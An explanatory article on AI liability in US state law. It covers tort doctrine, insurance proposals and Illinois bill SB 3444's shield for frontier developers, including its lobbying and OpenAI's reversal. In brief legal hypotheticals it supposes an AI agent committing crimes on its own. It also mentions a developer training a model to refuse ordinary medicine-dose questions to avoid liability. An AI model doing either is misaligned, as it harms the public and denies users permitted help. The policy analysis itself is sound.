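# Liability Limits for AI Companies in US State Law: Lobbying, Public Criticism and the Fate of the Bills

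## What a liability limit is and why AI developers want one

A liability limit is a legal rule that restricts when injured people can recover money from whoever harmed them, or how much they can recover. In the United States it mostly restricts tort law, under which people sue those who wrongfully injured them. State courts developed tort law case by case, but state legislatures can change it by statute, which makes them the natural place for AI companies to seek protection. Since 2024, legislators in California, Illinois, New York and several other states have taken up bills on who pays when an AI model helps cause serious harm. Many of these bills concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most powerful models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Legislators usually define them by computing power (10^26 operations in training), training cost or revenue. Some developers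 have asked for limits on suits against them, and some have opposed bills that would make such suits easier. The most direct request came in Illinois in 2026, where SB 3444 would have shielded developers from suits over mass-casualty events.

### Suing a developer today

Take a case of the kind legislators have in mind. A man with no scientific training gets a chatbot's help in poisoning a town's water. Hundreds of people fall ill, and one of them sues the company that trained the model. (She could sue the poisoner too, but he is in prison and has no money.)

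Her safest claim is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. She must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that courts compensate injuries of that kind. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The duty exists even without a contract. An article on the legal site Lawfare explains that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and that a developer can breach it when building, storing or releasing a system.

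Software makers have nonetheless rarely paid damages. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* gives two reasons: they sell software "as is", under terms of service that disclaim all liability, and lawyers have struggled to say what a careful programmer would have done. The disclaimers matter less to the woman in the example, who never signed anything. But negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss or emotional distress, so Ramakrishnan finds that a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent has no negligence claim against the developer under current doctrine.

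Product liability, the law on defective products, could reduce what a plaintiff has to prove. Under one test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than consumers legitimately expect, however careful the maker was. Another test weighs the design's risks against its usefulness and in practice comes close to negligence. Both tests require a product, and courts disagree about whether software is one. In May 2025 a Florida federal court let a product claim go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The company had argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. A California court took the opposite view in a social media case known as K.G.M., where the plaintiffs won on negligence but their product claims never reached the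 jury, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Another article on Lawfare proposes treating AI as a product, whatever its physical form, because of the scale of harm it can do. In suits over a 2025 mass shooting, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Even a clear ruling for plaintiffs would not cover every case. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability applies only to things a company sells or distributes. If the poisoner had used a stolen copy of an unreleased model, the developer could be liable only for negligence.

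Strict liability doesn't require fault, so people must pay for the damage they cause even if they took every precaution. Courts apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who gives these examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*, thinks frontier AI belongs in the same class. Courts would have to stretch existing doctrine to agree. Ramakrishnan notes that they have generally refused to apply strict liability to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them, and that the current Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, excludes any activity in common use.

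Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how much the choice matters. Weil argues that negligence fails when a model does harm that nobody could have predicted or prevented, because the developer skipped no precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent, just as a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug too harmful for anyone to take. He looked for developers that had defended themselves by calling their model's behavior unpreventable and found none; the developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. This supports his view somewhat, but the suits so far mostly concern the danger chatbots pose to vulnerable users, which developers could hardly call unforeseen.

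Causation is harder for the plaintiff to prove. She has to show that the man could not have poisoned the water without the model, and that the poisoning would not have happened if the developer had been careful. If the developer skipped a round of safety tests, she has to show that the tests would have led to a safer release. Judges often relax these requirements. For instance, when a maker fails to warn of a danger, courts let the jury presume that the user would have followed a warning. Ramakrishnan observes that courts tend to be more lenient on causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

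A developer could also blame the poisoner, since defendants have long argued that a third party's deliberate crime breaks the causal chain between their own conduct and the injury. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will make this argument whenever a user has "jailbroken" a model, or tricked it out of its safeguards. The article would allow the defense only for sophisticated jailbreaks, because otherwise a company could build weak safeguards and then use their failure as a defense. Even now the argument does not always work, because courts often hold the owner of a dangerous thing responsible when a thief misuses it, provided the harm was severe and easy to foresee.

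Foreseeability is hard to apply to AI. A developer cannot predict which error a model will make in response to a new input, and a user cannot predict which steps an AI agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that unless courts find a way to divide the fault, either victims will go without compensation or developers will face liability they cannot predict.

### What a statute can take away

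A legislature can remove some or all of these claims. The options below are ordered roughly from most to least protective of companies, although a very low damages cap can cost a plaintiff more than a narrow immunity.

- Full immunity bars the claim, however careless the company was.
- A higher fault standard lets the claim through only if the plaintiff proves something worse than negligence. Usually that is recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk. SB 3444 took this form.
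- A damages cap leaves the claim alone and limits the payout.
- An affirmative defense defeats the claim if the defendant proves certain facts, such as holding a certificate from an approved body. The company carries the burden of proof, but once it has met that burden its actual carelessness may no longer count.
- A presumption of reasonable care makes the court start from the assumption that a company which followed the statute was careful. The plaintiff can still prove otherwise.
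- Enforcement by the attorney general alone means that only the state's chief legal officer can sue over a violation of the statute.

Two labels can apply to more than one item on this list. A liability shield frees a company from liability for specified harms if it meets stated conditions. A safe harbor treats a company as compliant, or protects it from claims, if it follows a named procedure or standard. California's SB 813 would have protected developers who met standards set by third parties, and AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes it as a shield. Colorado's first AI act, which covered businesses that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing, offered much less protection. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, from the free-market think tank AEI, criticizes the act for giving businesses that fully complied only a presumption of reasonable care.

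Giving enforcement to the attorney general alone does not make developers immune from private lawsuits. Suppose a new statute requires developers to publish a safety plan and denies a private right of action, meaning permission for individuals to sue over a violation. The woman in the example could not sue over a missing plan, but she could still sue for negligence over the poisoned water. Negligence claims come from the common law, which the statute does not change unless its text says otherwise. In many states she could even offer the missing plan as evidence of carelessness. Whether a bill limits liability therefore depends on whether its text bars or restricts claims under *other* law.

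State attorneys general can act without an AI statute. Eight of them sued OpenAI in their own state courts in October 2026, as *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes. AI Frontiers doubts that their offices have the staff and expertise to be the *only* enforcers.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of contributing to a disaster that does $10 billion of damage, and extra testing and safeguards costing $20 million would halve that chance. The expected harm would fall from $100 million (1 percent of $10 billion) to $50 million. Under a common economic reading of negligence, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Skipping the extra testing and safeguards would therefore be careless, because they cost $20 million and prevent $50 million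 of expected harm.

Under a negligence rule, a developer will take the precaution, because it costs $20 million and skipping it would mean expected damages of $100 million. If the disaster happens anyway, the developer owes nothing, because it was careful.

If the legislature instead requires recklessness, it is no longer enough to show that skipping the tests was careless. The plaintiffs must prove that the developer knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. If they have a one in ten chance of proving that, skipping the tests costs the developer an expected $10 million, which is half the price of running them. Testing saves the developer money only if the chance of proof is above one in five.

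Under negligence, a developer with assets of $1 billion cannot lose more than that. Its expected cost of skipping the precaution is 1 percent of $1 billion, again $10 million, so it again skips the precaution. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A $1 billion damages cap would give a company with plenty of money the same incentive.

| Rule and developer | Expected cost of skipping | Expected cost of taking the precaution | Cheaper course |
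|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, able to pay in full | $100 million | $20 million | Take it |
| Recklessness, able to pay in full, one-in-ten chance of proof | $10 million | $20 million | Skip it |
| Negligence, assets of $1 billion | $10 million | $20 million | Skip it |
| Negligence, assets of $3 billion | $30 million | $20 million | Take it |
| Strict liability, assets of $3 billion | $30 million | $35 million | Skip it |

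The bottom two rows illustrate one of Ramakrishnan's arguments for negligence over strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer that spends $20 million on the precaution must still pay if disaster strikes. Its remaining 0.5 percent chance of losing its $3 billion adds an expected $15 million to its costs. Under negligence, taking the precaution also frees the developer from liability, which is worth most to a company that a single verdict could destroy. In Ramakrishnan's own example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion must choose between a release with a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with the same risk of causing $5 trillion. Strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it.

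The example makes negligence liability look more effective than it may be, because the plaintiff could have trouble proving causation. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the disaster. If the precaution would have halved the risk, the chance that it would have prevented any particular disaster is only 50%, and a strict judge could dismiss the case. The incentive to take the precaution therefore depends on courts being lenient about causation, which they often have been but do not have to be.

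Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion bill or would be judgment-proof. He takes that sum to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, while smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Anthropic and OpenAI might manage by raising new money, if their investors did not panic. Trout used finances from mid-2025, which go out of date quickly in this industry, and he works for a company that insures AI risks.

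### The arguments for and against limits

Developers fear ruinous liability, especially when they cannot estimate it. A model is a general tool with millions of users, so a developer cannot list all the ways it might go wrong, which makes the risk hard for insurers to price. Trout finds that existing insurance policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are much of what a catastrophe caused by AI would involve. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument outside AI when it declined to hold manufacturers liable for other companies' products used with their own, partly because it doubted that anyone could insure against unknowable hazards.

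Liability can also keep useful things from the public. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that must pay whenever someone uses a model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine to harm herself. The developer would bear the whole cost of the harm but collect only a little of the benefit to everyone else who asked, so it would train the model to refuse such questions. Some manufacturers similarly stopped making vaccines because of lawsuits, before Congress moved most claims into a federal compensation program. AEI adds that special penalties for using AI favor large organizations, which can afford compliance, over start-ups and nonprofits.

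These are good arguments, but they don't justify a liability shield. AEI objects to liability that singles out AI. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability, and he thinks judges may need to dismiss weak negligence claims early so that developers keep releasing useful tools. Some in the industry say developers should owe nothing when others misuse their models, a position he calls indefensible. Neither argues that the makers of the most powerful models should be exempt from liability for ordinary carelessness, as they would be under a recklessness standard.

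On the other side, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, regards the main policy problem of frontier AI as developers imposing risks on other people without paying for them, and liability as the most direct answer. If a statute removes that liability, the risk and the losses remain, and injured people, their insurers or taxpayers pay the hospital bills. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), object to any single rule for all AI harms. They would apply negligence to some harms, product liability or strict liability to others, and special statutes to the rest. They expect that a blanket immunity modeled on Section 230, the statute that protects online platforms, would usually be unworkable.

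Lawsuits also make internal documents public, which helps regulators and embarrasses careless companies. But fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from creating those documents, because a developer that tests for a danger and records the results has created evidence for a future plaintiff. For this reason, Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone cannot govern frontier AI and calls for regulation before release. A supporter of limits could reply that developers will disclose more if they have less to fear, which is roughly the reasoning behind bills that offer protection in exchange for published safety plans. However, a recklessness standard fits that exchange poorly, because plaintiffs must prove what the developer knew, which is hardest when the company never tested for the danger.

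### Compulsory insurance

Several proposals try to keep developers liable without bankrupting them or leaving victims unpaid. The simplest is to require developers to carry insurance, as most states require of drivers. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes requiring it for training and deploying advanced systems. In the version summarized in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the required coverage increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages (sums beyond compensation) account for the risk of disasters too large to insure.

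Trout wants a narrower mandate that requires cover only for catastrophes and leaves everyday accidents to the ordinary insurance market. Ideally, the insurer would be a specialized mutual owned by the few large developers it covers, so that each has a reason to watch the others. He would also forbid developers to meet the requirement through an insurer they alone own. He hopes the mutual would inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and pay for safety research. Insurance can also backfire, because a company with cover has less to lose, and Trout collects cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. He thinks a broad and shallow mandate would be the worse option for AI.

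Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, favors an insurance requirement partly because it would push insurers to assess the risks. Weil cautions against having the government pay for the largest losses unless it also regulates, as it does with nuclear plants. Both spoke to Politico, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site.

### What earlier industries obtained, and what they gave

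The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the damages cap that Congress gave the nuclear industry in 1957, when companies would not build reactors without one. Each plant site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country pays up to $158 million per reactor into a common pool. With 95 reactors, the insurance and the pool together come to about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a surcharge. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for damage above the cap. In return for the cap, the owners accept all liability for public damage, and after a severe release they must waive most of their legal defenses, so victims need not prove carelessness. They also operate under a federal licensing agency. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*, victims can claim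 even when a third party caused the incident through theft or sabotage.

Supporters of Price-Anderson say it guarantees victims a source of money at little public cost, while critics call it a subsidy. No American accident has required payments from the second layer. The largest, Three Mile Island, led to about $71 million in payments. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Liability for a comparable accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion.

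Online platforms received broader protection with hardly any conditions. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects good-faith decisions to take material down. Congress hoped platforms would moderate more if doing so did not expose them to suits, but it did not require them to. They do have to tell customers about parental-control tools. The statute has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property. Its protection covers information that someone else provided, so it fits poorly with text that a chatbot composes itself. That helps explain why AI developers would want a law of their own.

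AI developers worry most about customers who use their products to commit crimes, a problem gun makers and dealers also faced. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most suits against them over crimes committed with their guns. A victim can still sue a seller who handed a gun to someone obviously dangerous, or a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, and some claims over defective guns survive. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously relied on the act to reject Mexico's suit against American gun makers. The act also requires licensed dealers to supply a safety lock or secure storage device with most handguns they sell. This requirement is much lighter than the nuclear industry's, and it provides no compensation to victims whose claims the act bars.

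### How a state bill moves

A bill starts with a sponsor, a legislator who files it, sometimes using text that a company or advocacy group drafted. The chamber's leaders send it to a committee, where witnesses testify for and against it. Much of what the public learns about a company's position comes from that testimony. The committee can amend the bill, vote to advance it or take no action. Many bills die because a deadline passes without a vote, although leaders can extend the deadline, as they did for SB 3444. A bill that advances goes to the full chamber and, if it passes, through the same process in the other chamber (Nebraska has only one). Both chambers must pass the same text. Amendments can change a bill's meaning entirely, so someone who supported a bill in February may have supported something quite different from what passes in May. Finally, the governor signs or vetoes the bill.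 Governors' staff often negotiate the wording before the final vote, and in New York the governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it the following year.

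## Illinois SB 3444: what the bill would have done

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the six-page *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), on February 4, 2026. Its main rule is that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and it met certain publication conditions. The rest of the bill defines terms or offers other ways to qualify for this protection. The bill stalled in committee, where BillTrack50 (2026), a site that tracks legislation, still lists it. The site shows no amended version, so this section analyzes the bill as introduced.

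### Which harms and which companies

A critical harm under the bill must involve the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property, and a frontier model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. The bill does not define serious injury or limit the count to people in Illinois.

The harm also has to come about in one of two ways. Either someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model itself, with no meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The crime must require intent, recklessness or negligence, and soliciting or assisting such a crime also counts. A disaster that happens any other way is not a critical harm, however many people it kills. For example, the bill would not protect a developer from liability if engineers relied on a model's faulty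 calculations and their bridge collapsed with 200 people on it.

The bill defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train or whose computing cost exceeded $100 million. Anyone who had trained such a model, or had started to, counted as a developer. PPC Land reports that *Wired* expected the definition to cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. A laboratory below both thresholds would have remained liable for ordinary carelessness, as would a deployer, such as a water company that puts a model in charge of its pumps.

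### What a developer had to do

The bill did not distinguish between kinds of claim, so it would have barred product liability and strict liability claims as well as negligence suits, unless the developer had been reckless or worse. It did not distinguish between plaintiffs either, so it arguably would have covered suits by the state attorney general as well as by victims' families. It did not assign either side the burden of proving whether the developer had been reckless.

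To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, a document describing how it manages the risk of critical harm. The protocol had to summarize, at a high level:

- how the developer tests for foreseeable critical harms
- which thresholds it uses to decide that a model is dangerous, and what it might do at each one
- how it reduces those dangers and checks that the measures work
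- whether and how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and tampering
- how it will monitor a model it deploys and respond to harm
- how it decides that a model's new risks call for more assessment

When it released the model, the developer would also have had to publish a transparency report summarizing its assessment results and the steps it took in response. It could have redacted both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, and no official would have seen the full versions. The seven items set no minimum standard, so a developer that used no outside assessors would only have had to disclose that.

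The developer also had to have *adhered* to its published protocol before releasing the model, which is the most demanding condition in the bill. A company that skipped a test it had promised would lose the shield even if nobody could show that it was reckless. But each company writes its own protocol, and vague promises are easier to keep. The duty also ends at release, so a developer that promised to monitor its deployed model and then neglected to do so would keep the shield unless the neglect was reckless.

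Several clauses made it easier to qualify. Under one, a developer could skip the documents and the duty to follow them if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. But the comparison had to be with a model the developer had evaluated, so a company could not release a long series of small updates and compare each one only with the one before it.

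A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's rules under Article 56 of its AI Act. According to PPC Land, these are the code of practice for general-purpose models that the EU finalized in July 2025. The developer could instead sign an agreement with a federal agency. Under that agreement, it would have to give the agency access to its models, help the agency evaluate dangers such as cyber and biological risks, and let the government release information about its evaluations of public models. The models would not have to pass any evaluation. The developer would then certify to the Illinois attorney general that it had such an agreement.

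This part of the bill is loosely drafted. A developer that takes either option is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which includes the condition about recklessness. Read literally, this might protect a company that had accepted the EU rules even if it had recklessly caused a disaster. A court would probably reject that reading, since a company does not "comply" with a condition about how a harm came about, but a developer's lawyers would surely have argued for it.

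A developer could also have qualified for the shield by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. Tolomia (2026) notes in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that California and New York had already passed laws requiring safety reports. If a court had found those laws similar enough, a developer that obeyed them could have claimed the Illinois shield without doing anything new.

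The entire act, including its liability shield, would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. Developers would then have faced ordinary negligence law again unless Congress enacted its own liability protection.

The bill has no penalties. A developer that published nothing would have broken no rule and would only have gone without the liability shield. The only conduct the bill calls a violation is making a false or misleading certification to the attorney general, and it sets no fine for that. According to PPC Land, an OpenAI spokesperson told *Politico* that the company wanted a framework with penalties like those in California and New York.

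### Five cases

Suppose that Illinois law governs, and that the developer has published both documents and followed its protocol.

| Case | Critical harm? | What plaintiffs must show |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use a model to make a pathogen that kills 150 people | Yes, weapons route | Recklessness or intent |
| The same pathogen kills 60 people and seriously injures nobody else | No | Negligence |
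| Hackers direct a model through a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage | No | Negligence |
| An AI agent acting alone does the same damage | Yes, autonomous route | Recklessness or intent |
| The pathogen kills 150 people, and the developer was negligent but not reckless | Yes, weapons route | Recklessness or intent, so they lose |

If the developer in the first case took reasonable care, the bill would make little difference. The families would lose a negligence suit anyway, and the bill would protect the company only from the less certain claims based on product or strict liability. If the developer was reckless, it would be liable with or without the bill.

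The bill would have mattered most in the last case. If the developer skipped a biological screening test that any careful company would have run, the families could win under ordinary law by proving that the test would have prevented the attack. Under SB 3444, they would have lost unless the developer had promised the test in its protocol. This would have given developers a legal reason to promise as little as possible.

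In the second case, the families can sue for negligence because fewer people died. But the bill counts serious injuries together with deaths, so another 40 seriously ill survivors would restore the developer's shield. The developer would then want to prove that its model had hurt more people than the families claimed. Most pathogens that kill 60 people would make at least 40 others seriously ill, so few real outbreaks of this size would fall below the threshold.

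The developer has no shield in the third case, because the hackers used no weapon of the listed kinds and directed the model themselves. Their victims may still struggle to recover damages, since negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss. When the agent acts alone, the shield applies, because breaking into computers is a crime that requires intent. This is odd, because victims of the agent may have nobody to sue except the developer and whoever deployed it, whereas victims of the hackers can at least pursue a criminal.

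Many attacks would fall between these two cases. If a hacker types one sentence and an agent does everything else over the next two days, the bill does not make clear whether that sentence counts as a "meaningful human intervention". The developer would argue that it does not.

### What press summaries left out

Press summaries often made the shield look broader than it was. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) gives the thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion and mentions weapons as an example, but leaves out the autonomous route, so a reader would conclude that the shield covered the hackers in the third case. Tolomia lists the development of a weapon as a separate kind of critical harm, alongside mass casualties and property damage, which would mean that a developer was shielded for a chemical weapon that killed two people. The key points at the top of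 *OpenAI Is Backing a Bill to Shield AI Companies From Catastrophic Harm* (Landes) mention "deaths over 100 or billion-dollar disasters" but neither route.

PPC Land describes both routes correctly but, like Munis and Tolomia, omits the duty to adhere to the protocol. The omission makes what the developer must do in return look like mere paperwork. The legislature's synopsis, printed above the bill, may have contributed to these omissions, since it mentions neither the adherence duty nor the two routes.

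Munis and Tolomia do not mention the exemption for similar models or the option of qualifying through EU rules or a federal agreement, which made the bill look stricter than it was. The coverage was correct in its main complaint that a developer could carelessly contribute to a mass killing and owe the victims nothing.

### Legal opinion and the best case for the bill

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University who studies AI liability, told Munis that intent or recklessness is not a common standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, where the defendant's state of mind typically does not matter. She was comparing the bill with strict liability, which courts have not yet extended to AI developers, so her comparison overstates how far the bill departed from current law. Lior also warned that intent would be very hard to prove. The bill would also have allowed liability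 for recklessness, though that is hard to prove too.

Gabriel Weil, whose case for tort law as the main tool of AI governance appears above, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". He said it would have given developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. Weil is not neutral, since he has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. "Near total" overstates the shield for cyberattacks directed by people, but it seems fair for weapons, especially since a developer might have qualified by obeying laws that already bound it elsewhere. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called SB 3444 a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time", in a remark from the AI publication *Transformer* reprinted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026).

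Elena Gurevich, a technology attorney quoted by PPC Land, objected to the bill's definition of an AI model as a "component of a system". She argued that this wording obscures who is legally responsible and could take in components that are not AI. This problem seems minor, because the bill shields only developers of frontier models, which it identifies by computing power and cost.

The best case for SB 3444 is that it offered a route to common standards. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified that a patchwork of inconsistent state rules could cause friction without making anyone much safer, and that state laws work best when they lead toward a federal system. Parts of the bill fit this aim well. A developer could have met its requirements with the protocol it used in Europe or another state, and Illinois would have deferred to a federal law. The bill would also have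 given companies a reason to let federal experts test their models. A supporter could add that liability does least to deter catastrophes, since many developers would be unable to pay the damages.

None of this required a shield, since legislators could have attached the same clauses on European, federal and out-of-state rules to a law that made publication compulsory and fined companies that did not comply. In May 2026 OpenAI disowned the liability provision, and Niedermeyer said the company had backed SB 3444 for its contribution to a coordinated approach to safety. That is hard to reconcile with the text, because the bill's safety requirements exist only as conditions for the shield. Without it, SB 3444 would have required almost nothing.

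### Would the shield have survived in Illinois courts?

The Illinois Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected laws that limit what injured people can recover. In 1995 the legislature capped damages for pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $500,000 in suits over death, injury or property damage. Vernon Best challenged the cap after his forklift collapsed and engulfed him in burning hydraulic fluid. In *Best v. Taylor Machine Works* (1997), the court held that the cap violated the state constitution's ban on special legislation, meaning laws that favor a select group without a sound reason. The cap reduced awards only for people with the worst injuries, and it relieved some wrongdoers of part of what they owed. The plaintiffs gave the example of a man who loses one leg in each of two accidents and recovers $400,000 each time. If he lost both legs in one accident and a jury awarded him $800,000,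 he could keep only $500,000.

The same objection applies more strongly to SB 3444. If two people died from the same pathogen because of the same careless omission, only the family of the one who died in the smaller outbreak could have recovered for negligence. The worst-injured plaintiffs would have lost all of their compensation, not just part of it as under the 1995 law. The bill also favored the largest developers over smaller competitors, which would have remained liable.

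The state would have had a respectable defense. Courts presume that a statute is valid, and a classification survives a special-legislation challenge if it is rationally related to a legitimate state interest. The justices in *Best* accepted that legislators may change the common law and limit remedies. The defendants in that case also cited an earlier decision in which the court upheld a transit authority's immunity for failing to protect people from crimes by others, which is close to the protection SB 3444 offered for harms involving weapons. Illinois could have argued that catastrophes need separate treatment because insurers cannot cover them. But the court struck down the 1995 damages cap even though the legislature had supported it with eight findings about the damages it limited, and SB 3444 contains no findings.

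The court's next major ruling on damages would have helped opponents less. A 2005 law capped the same kinds of damages in medical malpractice cases, at $500,000 against doctors and $1 million against hospitals. In the test case, *Lebron v. Gottlieb Memorial Hospital* (2010), the plaintiffs alleged that mistakes around the delivery had left a baby, Abigaile Lebron, with severe brain injury. The Illinois Supreme Court struck down the cap 4–2 because it violated the separation of powers. Judges may reduce an excessive award after looking at the facts, and a plaintiff who rejects the reduction gets a new trial. The 2005 law instead required judges to cut awards to the cap automatically. According to McBride's *We're Going After Lebron v. Gottlieb Memorial Hospital*, this was the third time in 35 years that the court had struck down caps on compensatory damages.

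A liability shield, unlike a damages cap, defeats the claim before there is an award to reduce. The defendants in *Lebron* warned that the court's reasoning would endanger statutes that remove negligence liability, such as those protecting Good Samaritans, emergency medical providers and landowners who let the public use their land for free. The court declined to rule on those statutes, but it observed that none of them required a judge to reduce a jury's award for pain and suffering to a fixed limit regardless of the facts. A full shield may therefore be safer from this challenge than a cap, even though it takes more from victims.

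The special-legislation argument was therefore the greater threat to SB 3444. The statutes that the *Lebron* defendants listed mostly protect people who volunteer, respond to emergencies or give something away. A court could find good reasons for those protections but none for protecting a large company from liability for selling a product carelessly. The outcome is uncertain because neither ruling involved this kind of liability shield.

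### Victims in other states

The bill contains nothing about suits in other states, and its effect there would probably have been small. When an injury case involves several states, the court decides which state's law to apply, and many courts start with the law of the place where the injury happened. Someone poisoned in Indiana could sue there, or in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Neither court would have had much reason to apply an Illinois statute. Even an Illinois court might have applied Indiana law to the claim.

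People injured in Illinois would have had more trouble avoiding the bill's liability shield. They could have sued in California, but a California court might still have applied Illinois law because the injury happened in Illinois.

The bill would have counted victims everywhere toward its threshold of 100. If an outbreak had killed five people in Illinois and 145 elsewhere, the five Illinois families would have had to prove recklessness, while most of the other families could probably have sued for negligence. Protection in one state would therefore have removed only a small part of the risk for a developer that sells its models nationwide. The bill would have been far more useful to such a developer as a model for other legislatures or for Congress.

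## Illinois SB 3444: lobbying, criticism and OpenAI's reversal

SB 3444 was in the Illinois Senate for two months before public argument about it began. On April 9, 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI was backing the bill, which would shield AI companies from lawsuits over catastrophes. By mid-May OpenAI had told the Senate that it did not support the shield, and on May 22 the bill returned to the committee where it had started. The procedural dates below come from the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the bill's official log.

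| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| February 4 | Senator Bill Cunningham files SB 3444 |
| February 18 | The bill goes to the subcommittee on AI and social media |
| March 13 and 27 | The Senate moves the committee deadline, first to March 27 and then to April 24 |
| April 9 | The subcommittee holds its hearing, and *Wired* reports OpenAI's support |
| April 14 | *Politico* reports Cunningham's doubts that the shield will survive |
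| Week of April 13 | Anthropic announces its opposition |
| April 24 | The Senate moves the deadline to May 15 |
| Week of May 11 | OpenAI disavows the shield and endorses another bill, SB 315 |
| May 15 | The Senate moves the deadline to May 22 |
| May 22 | SB 3444 returns to the Assignments committee |

The filing, the first two extensions and the decision to hold a hearing came before the outcry. Rival companies, the governor's office and the bill's sponsor made public statements against the shield only afterwards. The lobbying is harder to date because the companies and legislators negotiated in private.

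### Two months in committee

Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, chaired the subcommittee that received his bill, so the bill did not stall because of a hostile chair. On March 26 the subcommittee announced a hearing for April 9. The notice, the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details* (2026), lists SB 3444 among 47 bills. Cunningham was therefore ready to discuss the bill publicly two weeks before *Wired* wrote about it.

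The delay is weak evidence about the bill's chances, because the extensions were probably routine. The subcommittee had dozens of other bills to consider, and the Senate kept extending the deadline for SB 3444 even after Cunningham and OpenAI had both backed away from the shield.

### The April 9 hearing

The hearing was for testimony, not votes. Cunningham said he wanted to find the best path forward among the many proposals (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). He presented SB 3444 himself and described it as an initiative of OpenAI. In the Illinois legislature, that phrase usually means that an organization asked the sponsor to file the bill, though the organization didn't necessarily write every clause.

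Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill on OpenAI's behalf, making the case described above against a patchwork of state rules. The concern is reasonable, because a developer releases the same model in every state. If two states require different tests or reports, the developer must do both or meet the stricter requirement. But this argument is about safety rules and gives no reason to change what an injured person must prove in court.

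Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology trade association, made a similar case at the hearing. Speaking about state AI laws in general, he said that smaller companies find it hard to keep up with a patchwork of state laws, and that Illinois risked becoming a "compliance outlier" where some companies would stop operating. Neither point is a strong argument for SB 3444, since the bill covered only companies that train the most expensive models, and its liability shield would have set Illinois apart from California and New York.

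Cutinello's summary suggests that the hearing focused on the bill's links to other rules. She describes SB 3444 as requiring companies either to follow the European Union's safety requirements or to sign an agreement with a federal agency, but both were optional. If Cunningham presented the bill this way, senators may have thought it stricter than it was. Cutinello's article later mentions the liability shield.

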